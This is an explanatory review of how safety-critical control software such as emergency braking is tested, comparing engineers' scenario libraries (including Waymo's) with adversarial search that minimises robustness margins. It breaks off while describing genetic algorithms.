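# Adversarial search compared with engineers' test cases and scenario libraries for testing safety-critical control software

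## Control software, test scenarios and two ways of choosing them

Control software reads a machine's sensors and sends commands to its brakes, motors or other moving parts, often many times a second. It brakes cars, keeps aircraft apart, holds trains to their speed limits and moves robot arms. It is safety-critical when a wrong command can injure or kill someone. No test programme can include every situation the machine may meet, so engineers need a way to choose which ones to test before the software enters service. In one approach, engineers write test cases themselves and keep the reusable ones in scenario libraries. In the other, called adversarial search, an algorithm runs tests in a simulator, measures how close each came to a failure, and uses the results to pick tests more likely to end in one.

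### The control loop

Automatic emergency braking is a simple example of control software. A 2024 rule from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, sets out what the system must do. Sensors measure the distance to a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and how fast the gap is closing. The software works out whether a collision is imminent. If it is, the system warns the driver, applies the brakes if the driver hasn't, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently. As the car slows and the gap changes, the sensors take new readings and the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting repeats. This cycle is called the control loop.

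The step that decides when to brake can be short. In *Implementing an Autonomous Emergency Braking with Simulink using two Radar Sensors* (2019), the controller combines the readings of two radars and divides the car's speed by its braking deceleration to get the time it needs to stop. It uses that time to schedule a warning, then partial braking, then full braking. *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (2023) tests a simpler function, which brakes whenever the vehicle ahead comes nearer than a fixed distance. Such a function can pass one test and fail another. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 6 metres to stop from 36 km/h and 25 metres from 72 km/h. If the threshold is 20 metres, the car stops before reaching a stationary obstacle at the lower speed but hits it at the higher one.

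Testing the control loop requires an environment that responds to the software. Suppose a tester replays the radar recording of a drive that ended in a collision. The software commands full braking, but the recorded gap still shrinks as it did in the original drive, so the tester learns when braking began but not whether it was enough. *Towards Continuous Integration and Continuous Delivery in the Automotive Industry* (2016) contrasts open-loop testing with rigs that calculate how the system's actions affect its environment and can therefore respond to a series of actions. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) describes how a driving simulator does this. At each time step, the simulator takes in the software's command and the other road users' movements, computes the new state of the scene, and returns new sensor data, such as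 a camera image.

Safety requirements are another reason to test the machine and its surroundings together. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a requirement that a car must not hit pedestrians concerns the pedestrians as much as the car. They also note that failures in such systems are sequences of events over time, which makes the number of possible tests combinatorially large.

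### Scenarios, oracles and operating conditions

Manufacturers traditionally showed that driver assistance systems were safe by driving many test kilometres. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, argue that this becomes uneconomic once the car drives itself, and propose deliberately varying the test situations instead. Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that proving safety by mileage would take an impractical amount of driving. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, date the general move to scenario-based testing to 2017.

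The system under test is either the control software or the vehicle or robot that runs it. A scenario describes the surroundings and how the other actors behave during one test. Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence that experts can discuss, such as "a car follows a truck around a curve in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. In this example, the parameters are the lane width, the radius of the curve and the positions of the two vehicles, with the condition that the truck stays ahead of the car. A concrete scenario fixes every value and is the only kind that can be run.

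One logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, and small differences between them can matter. *Simulations on Consumer Tests* (2015) simulated the emergency braking tests of Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that rates new cars for safety. Varying the car's speed within the tolerance allowed by the test procedure shifted the point at which the braking system triggered and produced some anomalies, so two laboratories could follow the procedure correctly and see different behaviour.

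A concrete scenario becomes a test case when someone adds the behaviour expected of the system. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, requires every test case to include that behaviour and its acceptable variations, as well as the configuration, the environmental conditions and the inputs over time. The test oracle is the rule that compares expected with actual behaviour and returns a pass or a fail. In the test environment described in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), the oracle is a separate tool from the simulator and the test case generator.

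Oracles are harder to write than they look. NHTSA's rule for emergency braking uses a simple one, that the car must not touch the vehicle or pedestrian dummy in front of it. A car that brakes when nothing is in the way would satisfy this requirement, so the rule also tests for false activation. For aircraft, Corso and colleagues give an example written in a formal language, which requires that two aircraft never be closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Such a formula can also measure the margin by which a flight kept or broke the limit, and search algorithms depend on such numbers.

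The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which the makers designed the system. NHTSA's rule draws a comparable boundary for emergency braking: the system must work above 10 km/h, up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and up to 73 km/h for pedestrians, in the environmental conditions that the track tests specify. The pedestrian tests include darkness because 77 percent of the pedestrians killed in the United States in 2019 died in the dark. A system can still perform unevenly within its boundary. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the rule's main deadline from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives as one reason that model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests.

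Engineers derive the parameters and ranges of their logical scenarios from this domain, and can omit details in the process. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) identifies the mismatch between people's description of the domain and its parameters as a major source of insufficient specifications. If the description includes night driving but the simulator offers only street-lit roads at night, neither engineers' tests nor search can produce an unlit road.

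### From model to test track

Engineers test control software at several levels, replacing simulated parts with real ones as development proceeds. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (Arrieta, 2025) describes the usual sequence. In model-in-the-loop testing, the software is still a model, connected to a simulation of the physical machine, and its outputs serve as reference values for later levels. In software-in-the-loop testing, executable code replaces the model and uses the fixed-point arithmetic of the target processor. Processor-in-the-loop testing runs the code on that processor to catch faults introduced by the compiler, though many teams skip this level. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the software runs in its actual control unit, with drivers and a real-time operating system, while a separate device emulates the physical world.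 At this level, engineers can check that commands arrive on time as well as that they are correct.

Tests can extend beyond the control unit to the vehicle itself. *From Code to Road* (2026) couples a real car with a simulated one. When the real car's camera detects a person, a digital copy of that person appears on the virtual track and both cars brake. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reviews other set-ups that use physical pedestrian dummies. Some researchers drive miniature cars on closed tracks, which *Simulation to Reality* (2025) presents as a cheaper and simpler alternative to full-scale vehicles. Of these arrangements, a test track with a full-size car and dummies is the most realistic and the most expensive.

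Simulation equipment is cheap, but simulations can be slow. Arrieta collects figures from earlier work: single industrial simulations that took up to an hour, driving simulations that needed ten minutes of computing for one minute of traffic, and 20 realistic test cases that took about 8.2 hours, or roughly 25 minutes each. Hardware-in-the-loop tests run in real time, so a faster computer does not shorten them. Teams also repeat their tests several times at each level as the design changes, which multiplies the total time spent on every test they keep.

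For the later levels, *FaultGene* (2026), which presents a tool for generating hardware-in-the-loop tests with injected faults, estimates that a research rig costs under $5,000 and a test car over $50,000, before insurance, maintenance, calibration and safety staff. It also estimates that a campaign of 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault would take 440 hours with the older workflow, including 240 to prepare the faults, at 12 hours for each type. The tool's developers say they cut the 12 hours to 10 minutes. That is their own estimate for their own tool, but it shows how much of a test campaign's time can go into preparation, which more machine time does not shorten.

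It makes sense to run each test on the cheapest set-up that is realistic enough for it. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) turns this into a procedure in which experts rate the cost of each test bench and each test case goes to the cheapest bench that is sufficiently valid. Cost also keeps adversarial search, which may need hundreds or thousands of runs, mostly in software simulation. According to the 2022 survey of driving-system testing, most of the methods it covers use software simulators because real-world testing is so expensive. A failure found in simulation is a failure of the software together with the simulator, so someone still has to check whether the real machine would behave the same way.

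### Who or what picks the tests

Engineers who choose tests by hand start from what they know. They trace each requirement to tests that would expose a breach of it, study which types of crash are most common, extract interesting moments from driving logs, and ask experienced colleagues what could go wrong. They end up with a set of test cases or a scenario library in which every entry has a reason that a reviewer can inspect. The tests also stay the same between software versions, so a changed result points to a change in the system. But the set is limited by how much time the engineers have and what they think of.

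Adversarial search starts from a space of possible tests, usually one or more logical scenarios, and an objective function, which is a number the algorithm tries to raise or lower. For emergency braking, this might be the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian. The algorithm runs some tests, then tries new values close to those that gave small distances, along with some from unexplored regions. People have to supply the van, the pedestrian and the rule for what counts as a failure, but they don't have to guess beforehand that a pedestrian walking at a certain speed from behind the van will defeat the software. Researchers call the search falsification when the aim is to find any input that makes the system violate a stated requirement.

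The two methods differ in whether they use feedback, since much of engineers' work is also automated. Zhou and colleagues review a growing number of tools that use generative AI, including large language models, to produce test scenarios from text, images or driving data. Such a tool performs adversarial search only if it uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones.

Comparing the two also requires simpler baselines. Random sampling draws parameter values by chance and ignores previous results. Corso and colleagues treat it as the naive method, which becomes inefficient or even unworkable when failures are rare. Systematic combination picks a few representative values from each parameter's range, with attention to the extremes, and combines them across parameters according to a plan. If a search finds no more failures than random sampling does in the same number of runs, feedback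 from earlier runs has not helped it find more. It is fair to compare a scenario library with random sampling in the same way, even if the library took a year to build, although few people would judge it on that result alone.

### Three questions for the evidence

Coverage is always a share of some defined set, such as requirements, branches in the code or combinations of parameter values, and tests can cover much of one set but little of another. Menzel and colleagues say that the systematic methods for choosing values generate test cases in an orderly way but provide no means of determining a meaningful coverage.

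The cause of an unanticipated failure can be anything from an unlucky value inside a range that engineers had already written down to a requirement that nobody thought to write. A method that is good at finding the first may be useless for finding the second.

A search algorithm can choose the test values, but it does not supply the simulator, the ranges, the oracle or the judgement of whether a failure matters. Search may save engineers time overall, or it may shift their effort from writing tests to sorting through results.

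Much of the research on search reports how many failures a method found, but these counts do not show how safe the system is. Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification, which looks for an example of failure, from failure probability estimation, which aims to establish how often the system would fail under a model of the conditions it will meet. If a search produces 200 collisions in 1,000 runs, this does not mean that the car would crash in a fifth of its journeys, because the algorithm was searching for collisions and some of them may be ones that no driver could have avoided. A search that finds no failures does not prove the system safe either, since it may have missed the scenarios in which the system fails.

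To estimate how safe a system is, testers need to draw tests in the proportions in which situations occur in the world, or correct for the difference. If a system failed on average once in 1,000 such tests, 3,000 independent tests would all pass only 5 percent of the time, so 3,000 passes in a row are fair evidence that the failure rate is lower. That evidence applies to the simulated world from which the tests were drawn. Cars and airliners have to meet failure rates far below one in 1,000, and a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. A method can find many more failures than another without supporting the claim that the system is safe.

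## How engineers write test cases and build scenario libraries

Engineers who write test cases by hand begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the machine could injure someone. For each hazard they write software requirements, and for each requirement they write one or more test cases, each with an expected result. The requirements define what the software has to do, but not which pedestrians, junctions and parked lorries to test it with. Engineers choose those using crash records, consumer test protocols and driving logs.

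### From a hazard to an expected result

One hazard in emergency braking is that the software fails to brake when the car closes on a slower vehicle while the driver is looking elsewhere. ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate such an event by how severe the injuries are likely to be, how often the driving situation occurs, and how well the driver or others could still avert the harm. Together, the ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with the strictest development and testing at D. Needless full braking on a motorway, with a lorry close behind, is a separate hazard with its own rating.

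Suppose the engineers want the car to avoid hitting a vehicle in its lane at closing speeds of up to 60 km/h. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 17.4 metres to lose that speed, and its brakes may need another 0.3 seconds, or 5 metres, to build up pressure. At 60 km/h the car covers the total of 22.4 metres in 1.34 seconds. The engineers round this up and write a requirement: when the car closes on a vehicle in its lane at up to 60 km/h, the software shall command full braking no later than 1.4 seconds before the predicted collision.

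In a test case for this requirement, a vehicle travels at a steady 20 km/h on a straight, dry road, and a car approaches it from behind at 80 km/h. The run starts 4 seconds before the predicted impact, when the gap is about 67 metres. The expected result is a full-braking command at least 1.4 seconds before the predicted impact, and no contact. By the same arithmetic, about one metre should remain between the vehicles.

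Writing the test also exposes a weakness in the requirement. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, 0.8 seconds would be enough, so a fixed threshold of 1.4 seconds makes the car brake when many drivers would still be steering around the obstacle. The engineers would probably set different thresholds for different speeds. They would also add a test in which the car passes a vehicle parked beside its lane and must not brake.

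Every item in this chain has an identifier, and the engineers record the links between items. For example, hazard H4 leads to requirement R12, which leads to test case T57. ISO 26262 requires a link from each safety requirement to its source, to the lower-level requirements or design that implement it, and to its verification specification. EN 50128, the European standard for software in railway control and protection systems (succeeded by EN 50716 in 2023), calls for similar links from requirements through design to tests. A railway hazard, such as a train running past the end of its permitted route, is linked to requirements and tests in the same way.

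The standards require these links because other people have to rely on the work. An assessor who did not write the software can start from any hazard and see whether anyone tested against it. An engineer who wants to change 1.4 seconds to 1.2 can find every test that the change affects. But testing can be poor even when the links are complete. One test case is enough to mark R12 as tested, and a hazard nobody listed has no requirement to trace. ISO 26262 also mainly covers malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards such as a camera that works as designed but misses a pedestrian against a low sun.

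### Where the scenarios come from

Engineers can take a first list of situations from crash statistics. In 2007, Najm and colleagues sorted police-reported crashes in the United States into 37 pre-crash scenarios for NHTSA, such as running into a vehicle that has stopped ahead. Each scenario is defined by what the vehicles were doing and by the event that made the crash imminent. The typology includes the frequency of each scenario, so engineers can start with the common ones. It covers the last few seconds before a crash much less well. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) points out that databases built from police reports and later investigations lack detail on how the road users moved before the crash, and that some types of collision often go unreported.

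Consumer test protocols turn common crash types into exact procedures. In three of Euro NCAP's scenarios, the test car approaches another car from behind. The car in front is stationary in one, moving slowly in another and braking in the third. *Large-Scale Evaluation of an Active Safety Algorithm with EuroNCAP and US NCAP*, by Berger, Block and colleagues, lists the values in force in 2015. In the braking scenario, both cars travel at 50 km/h, 12 or 40 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 2 or 6 metres per second squared. Combining the two distances with the two braking rates gives four tests. The laboratory has to repeat a run if the test car goes more than 1 km/h too fast or strays more than 0.1 metres from its line between 4 seconds before impact and the moment the system triggers.

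Such precision lets testers compare cars, but the tests cover very little of what can happen on a road, and differences within the tolerances can still change when a car brakes. Berger and colleagues, several of them at Volkswagen, simulated 2,178 variants of the scenario with a slow vehicle ahead and found a shift in braking of about 0.4 seconds, in which time the gap closes by more than two metres. The shift occurred at 40.1 km/h under the looser American tolerances, when the car weaved slightly.

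Reconstructed crashes and fleet logs give more detail. Specialists reconstruct a crash by working out the paths and speeds of everyone involved, and engineers can then put the software in the place of one of the drivers. Engineers can also use fleet logs to find collisions that a test driver may have prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, simulates what the car would have done if the test driver had not taken over. If the simulation ends in contact, engineers have a candidate for the library. The result depends on how the simulated road users react, and the real ones might have reacted differently.

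### One crash report at three levels of detail

*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short crash description from NHTSA. A driver who was watching for other vehicles and traffic controls did not see a pedestrian crossing a multi-lane road, and hit them. To turn this into a scenario, engineers can use the six-layer description from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated driving. The layers are the road, traffic infrastructure such as signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, objects including all road users, the environment, and digital information such as radio messages between vehicles. They work as a checklist, because when one is empty, engineers can check whether the crash report omitted that information or there was nothing to report.

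| Layer | Functional scenario | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Straight road with several lanes | 2 to 4 lanes, 3.0 to 3.7 m wide | 4 lanes, 3.5 m wide |
| Traffic infrastructure | Traffic signal further ahead | Signal 50 to 150 m ahead | Signal 100 m ahead, green |
| Temporary changes | None | None | None |
| Objects | Car drives straight on; pedestrian crosses from the right | Car at 30 to 60 km/h; pedestrian at 3 to 8 km/h, starting 2 to 6 m from the car's path | Car at 50 km/h; pedestrian at 5 km/h, starting 4 m from the path when the car is 40 m away |
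| Environment | Light and weather not reported | Daylight, dusk or lit darkness; dry or wet | Lit darkness, dry |
| Digital information | None | None | None |

The values are illustrative and do not come from the crash description. In the concrete scenario, the car and the pedestrian reach the same point after 2.9 seconds if neither reacts. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so the software has at most about two seconds to detect the pedestrian and start braking. The logical scenario also needs a condition that the car and the pedestrian reach the same point at the same moment, because in many combinations of values the pedestrian would otherwise be across the road long before the car arrived.

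Engineers fill such gaps from other sources. Kusano and colleagues take speeds and accelerations from naturalistic driving studies, which use instruments to record people's everyday driving, and from what Waymo's cars observe around them. The driver's divided attention is a different sort of gap because the software can't look away from the road. An engineer might drop this detail or replace it with something that could defeat a sensor, such as a parked van that hides the pedestrian. The report supports either choice, but the resulting tests differ.

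### Waymo's library of conflicts

Few companies have described a scenario library in as much detail as Waymo did in 2022. The library covers conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent braking or steering, but not sensor failures. Kusano and colleagues used a simple description language for types of road user, starting positions, manoeuvres, road features and traffic controls. They combined these elements systematically and removed combinations that lay outside the operational design domain or could not produce a conflict, such as two oncoming vehicles that both turn right. They then compared the rest with national crash databases, naturalistic driving studies, dashcam footage and Waymo's own logs to see whether any known type of crash was missing.

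Engineers have to adapt a library made for one city before using it in another. When Waymo prepared its driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, its engineers started from the scenarios for suburban Chandler, Arizona. They left out roundabouts and added light-rail crossings. In logs from cars with test drivers, encounters with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were about 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler, so the engineers added people who break out of a crowd into the car's path. They also added scooter riders who suddenly leave a crosswalk and a person who jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

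Most scenarios start as staged runs on a closed track. An instrumented car records sensor data, and engineers can later change the other actors' positions or speeds to make a collision harder to avoid. Mannequins replace people in runs that would be too dangerous for them. Engineers build scenes that a track can't offer, such as a tram crossing, entirely in simulation. They then run every candidate version of the software through the whole set in simulation.

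The team didn't try to cover every combination of values. When a vehicle pulls out of a driveway into the right-hand lane, for example, a parked vehicle that blocks the view matters, but whether the road has two lanes or five hardly does. They also concentrated on scenarios of medium difficulty, which separate a good driver from a slightly worse one. To check this, they varied a model driver's response time in steps and applied a statistical test to its failure rates in each group of scenarios. If a slower driver did not fail measurably more often in a group, they collected more scenarios for it.

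That model driver is also the standard against which Waymo scores its software. Its name, NIEON, stands for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict": a sober driver who is already looking in the right direction. Its response time follows a straight line fitted to human data,

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. A smaller *a* makes a faster driver, and Waymo uses a smaller value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. The model tries braking alone and swerving to either side, and keeps the best outcome, whereas a human has to choose without knowing how each would end. As Kusano and colleagues acknowledge, no real driver performs at this level all the time.

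To pass, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the NIEON model driver in each of 35 groups of conflicts, and also for vehicles and for vulnerable road users as a whole. A collision counts as a serious-injury event when the estimated probability of serious injury reaches 5 percent between vehicles, 1.5 percent for child pedestrians, or 10 percent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The software passed on the San Francisco and Phoenix set, which held over 13,000 scenarios, 48 percent of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo built the library and the model driver and set the pass mark, so it was assessing its own product.

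To check the library's coverage, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed from test drivers' takeovers on the road. The library had no matching scenario for 106 of them, about a quarter, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. That is a large share for a library built from national crash data and years of test driving, but the team found the gaps before the driverless service began and added scenarios to close them.

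People still have to interpret the results of a fixed set of scenarios. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software version had more simulated contacts than the previous one. An examination showed that the old version tended to pass close by the pedestrian with light braking, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and left the software unchanged, since it still met the criteria.

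### What Waymo has published since

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026), published by SAE International, describes largely the same method and uses the same example of San Francisco and Phoenix. In the reconstructed fatal crashes in Scanlon (2026), the software prevented 12 of 16 conflicts and NIEON prevented 10. The software removed 93 percent of the serious-injury risk, and NIEON removed 84 percent. Kusano and colleagues cited the same 84 percent figure in 2022, so these results probably come from an older study and are weak evidence about Waymo's current software.

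The model driver has changed more. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced ReD ("reference driver"), a successor to NIEON developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person would react. ReD also models how a careful driver revises beliefs about what others intend, chooses between braking and swerving, and slows down early to avoid a conflict. It needs no human annotation, so it could score thousands of scenarios automatically. The research appeared in a journal as Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, and four of its seven authors work at Waymo. The company has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outsiders can examine the benchmark.

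A driver model that anticipates trouble could provide a stricter test. Suppose a car drives at full speed past a delivery van with its doors open, and someone steps out. NIEON models the driver's response from the moment of surprise, so it tests whether that driver would have braked in time. A model like ReD could show that a careful driver would have slowed before anyone appeared.

### Language models that turn crash narratives into scenarios

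Turning a crash report into a runnable scenario by hand is slow, and several research groups now use language models for it. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) starts from California's reports on crashes involving automated cars. A language model extracts the road users from the text, describes what each one did as a sequence of actions from a set of 13, and assigns each one of seven positions relative to the automated car. A program then picks a matching stretch of simulated road, and the language model writes the scenario in OpenSCENARIO, a standard file format.

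Removing duplicate reports left 33 scenarios. The researchers varied behaviour, paths, vehicle properties and weather to turn these into 4,373 scenarios, about 130 for each report, and ran them on Autoware, an open-source driving system. They counted 1,788 unexpected behaviours, including clumsy or jerky driving as well as unsafe driving. Most of the variety in the scenarios also comes from these variations rather than from the reports filed with the authorities.

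Gao and colleagues gave their system 123 scenario descriptions from NHTSA, United Nations vehicle regulations and the test routes of the CARLA driving simulator, and it turned 76 percent of them into programs that ran. Human evaluators then compared each running scenario with its description, layer by layer, and found an average match of 76 percent as well. Gao and colleagues multiply the two percentages to get an overall accuracy of 58 percent. Because this is an average score, it doesn't measure how many scenarios an engineer could use unchanged.

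The road layer matched its descriptions at 91 percent, but the moving-object layer matched at only 58 percent, and the movements of other road users usually matter most in a crash scenario. The results also depended heavily on the language model and its instructions. Gemini-3-Flash produced the best figures when given detailed guidance and worked examples. Without them, it produced no running scenarios, and none of the five open models exceeded 2 percent even with the guidance and examples. Two earlier methods, run on the same Gemini model, reached 30 and 16 percent.

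In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) filtered out most of their crash records before using a language model. They started with 2,295 crashes reported to NHTSA and removed those with a redacted narrative, which left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which the vehicles went straight or turned, because the simulator could easily reproduce those movements. This left 235 crashes, about a tenth of the original set, of which 214 happened at intersections. A library built this way would mostly test intersections, partly because of what the simulator could handle.

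Where a crash does not suit the simulator or the system under test, their language model also replaces it with a plausible invented one. This may produce a useful test, but it weakens the main reason for starting from a crash record, which is that the event really happened. A final step adjusts the numbers to shrink the smallest gap between the vehicles, which amounts to a small adversarial search.

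*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) takes the opposite approach and tries to stay close to the crash report. Its language model reads the crash sketch along with the text, and the researchers compare the output with a trusted reference. In 2,000 random variations of each scenario, the simulated vehicles consistently committed the violations in the original reports, such as running a red light. This is good evidence that the conversion preserved the event, but it doesn't show whether the event is a demanding test for a given car.

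People therefore still have to check that the scenario runs, that the road users move as the report describes, and that the model has not made up details missing from the report. There is no agreed way to do this. Zhou and colleagues found that all the earlier surveys they reviewed named validation as a major difficulty because there are no standard measures of scenario quality. They also treat the claims for tools such as Txt2Sce as still needing independent confirmation.

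### Strengths, weaknesses and the maintainers' replies

A maintained library gives engineers tests they can explain and repeat. Waymo's team records each category of conflict, the test request derived from it and the resulting concrete scenarios in one issue-tracking system, where a reviewer can approve or question each step. When the team ran the same software through the set about ten times, a group's collision score usually varied by no more than 1.5 percent, so a larger change between two versions probably comes from the software. Kusano and colleagues say they do not use adversarial search, which they call adaptive sampling, partly because they need to make such comparisons.

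Each realistic scenario that Waymo stages requires trained drivers, a test coordinator, a second coordinator to review the plan, and dry runs in which only one actor moves at a time. But the company says that it can reuse a recorded run to test every later software version, and that simulated sensor data has become good enough to replace a growing share of track testing.

Scenario libraries also go out of date. Parashar and Fan argue that hand-designed test suites need regular revision as sensors and functions improve, and that they cannot adapt to the weak points of a particular car. In their example, a standard test with a braking car ahead varies the speeds but leaves out roadworks, which make a failure much more likely. To keep its library current, Waymo continues to add scenarios from road testing, new crash data and each new service area. This works for events that someone has seen,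 but the fleet often has to encounter a problem before it is added to the library.

Critics also object that such libraries favour events that have already happened. Waymo's engineers reply that people will go on making the same mistakes around automated cars, so the record of human crashes remains a good guide to what those cars will face. This argument is persuasive for conflicts that humans start. Waymo has begun to rely on generated scenes for situations that no car in its fleet has encountered. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator that produces camera and lidar data for such scenes. It is built on Genie 3, a model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos.

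Mistakes that only software makes are a harder problem. Waymo's selection rule includes few scenarios that NIEON handles easily, on the reasoning that the software would handle them too and the comparison would show no difference. But software can fail where any attentive person would succeed, for instance by misreading a picture of a pedestrian on the side of a bus. Kusano and colleagues accept that such failures are possible and leave them to other parts of Waymo's testing, including hazard analysis, tests of individual components and simulations that run new software on old driving logs. They also grant that adaptive sampling is useful for finding them. They favor the fixed set for comparing software versions, and a team can still search for new failures separately and add them to the library.

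## How adversarial search looks for failures

If a test returns only pass or fail, 200 passes in a row give a search algorithm no hint about where to look next. The usual objective function for falsification is therefore the robustness margin, *ρ*. It is positive when a run met the requirement and negative when the run broke it, and its size shows by how much. Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem:

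find the scenario parameters *x* that minimise *ρ*(*x*), and stop as soon as *ρ*(*x*) < 0.

Here *x* may be a few fixed values, such as the car's speed and the distance at which a pedestrian steps out, or a long list that describes how an input changes over time. A margin of exactly zero is inconclusive, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) points out. The algorithm needs no information about how the software works.

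### From a requirement to a margin

A computer can calculate the margin only if the requirement is written in a formal language. A common choice for control software is signal temporal logic, which combines conditions on measured signals using time limits and operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each basic condition yields a margin by subtraction, and fixed rules combine these margins into one number for the whole run.

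| Part of the requirement | Its margin |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | 120 minus the speed |
| not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A, within a time window | the smallest margin of A in the window |
| eventually A, within a time window | the largest margin of A in the window |

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through an example from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. The system is a simulated car with an automatic transmission, and its speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The margin is 120 minus the highest speed in that window. The search varies seven throttle values and three brake values, spaced evenly over 50 seconds, and the tool interpolates between them. With the throttle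 fully open at the first three points and closed afterwards, the car peaked at 119.6 within the window, a margin of +0.42. It passed 120 shortly after the window closed, when the limit no longer applied. With the throttle fully open throughout, the car reached 120.2 within the window, violating the limit with a margin of −0.21.

The same rules give a margin for the aircraft requirement from the first section, which has limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. At each moment, the margin is the larger of two differences, the horizontal distance minus 500 feet and the vertical distance minus 100 feet. If the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically, the differences are −50 and +30 feet, so the margin is 30 feet. The margin for the whole flight is the smallest of these values.

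Because the rules keep only the smallest or largest value, one signal at one moment decides the result, and a search can get closer to a failure without any change in the margin. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists another requirement for the same car: if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. To break it, a test has to keep the engine below 3,000 and still get the car to 35. Suppose a run peaks at 3,400 revolutions per minute and a speed of 30. The engine is 400 above its threshold and the speed is 5 below its limit, and the margin is the larger number, 400. A second run with the same engine peak but a top speed of 34 also has a margin of 400, although it came closer to breaking the speed limit.

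In their survey of search algorithms, Corso and colleagues describe two ways to address this problem. Engineers can scale each signal by its range, if they know the range in advance. Alternatively, the tool can calculate a separate margin for each signal and use a second algorithm to choose which margin to lower next.

### An illustration: a pedestrian steps out

This example uses invented figures. A car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into its path and stands still. The software takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car covers 5 metres during the delay and 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.3 metres while braking, so it needs 13.3 metres to stop. The margin is the distance between the car and the pedestrian when the pedestrian steps out, minus 13.3 metres.

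Engineers have written tests at 15, 20 and 30 metres, and the car passes all three. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the software reacted with no delay.

| Pedestrian steps out at | Margin | Result | Same brakes, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m (written test) | +16.7 m | stops | stops |
| 20 m (written test) | +6.7 m | stops | stops |
| 15 m (written test) | +1.7 m | stops | stops |
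| 12 m (found by search) | −1.3 m | hits at 4.0 m/s | stops |
| 9 m (found by search) | −4.3 m | hits at 7.2 m/s | stops |
| 6 m (found by search) | −7.3 m | hits at 9.4 m/s | still hits |

The margins in the engineers' tests shrink as the pedestrian gets closer. An algorithm that looks for smaller margins tries shorter distances and soon finds a collision, for example at 12 metres. The engineers had thought of the right scenario but had not tested the distances that cause a collision.

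If the search continues, its results become less useful. Below 8.3 metres, no controller could stop the car in time, however fast it reacted. The margin keeps falling as the distance shrinks, so an algorithm that only minimises the margin moves towards the shortest distance in the range, where the pedestrian appears directly in front of the bumper. The failures that better software could prevent by braking lie between 8.3 and 13.3 metres.

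This problem is easy enough to solve without a search algorithm. If the distances range from 5 to 40 metres, random sampling produces a collision about one time in four, and an engineer can calculate the limit by hand. Search becomes worthwhile when a scenario has many interacting parameters, failures are rare and nobody can write down a formula for the margin.

### Genetic algorithms and Bayesian optimisation

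A genetic algorithm keeps a population of scenarios and improves it over many generations. Suppose each scenario has three parameters: the car's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian steps out, and whether the road is dry or wet. The algorithm draws perhaps 50 scenarios at random, simulates them and records their margins. It then repeats four steps:

1. Select: it picks pairs of scenarios as parents, favouring those with low margins.
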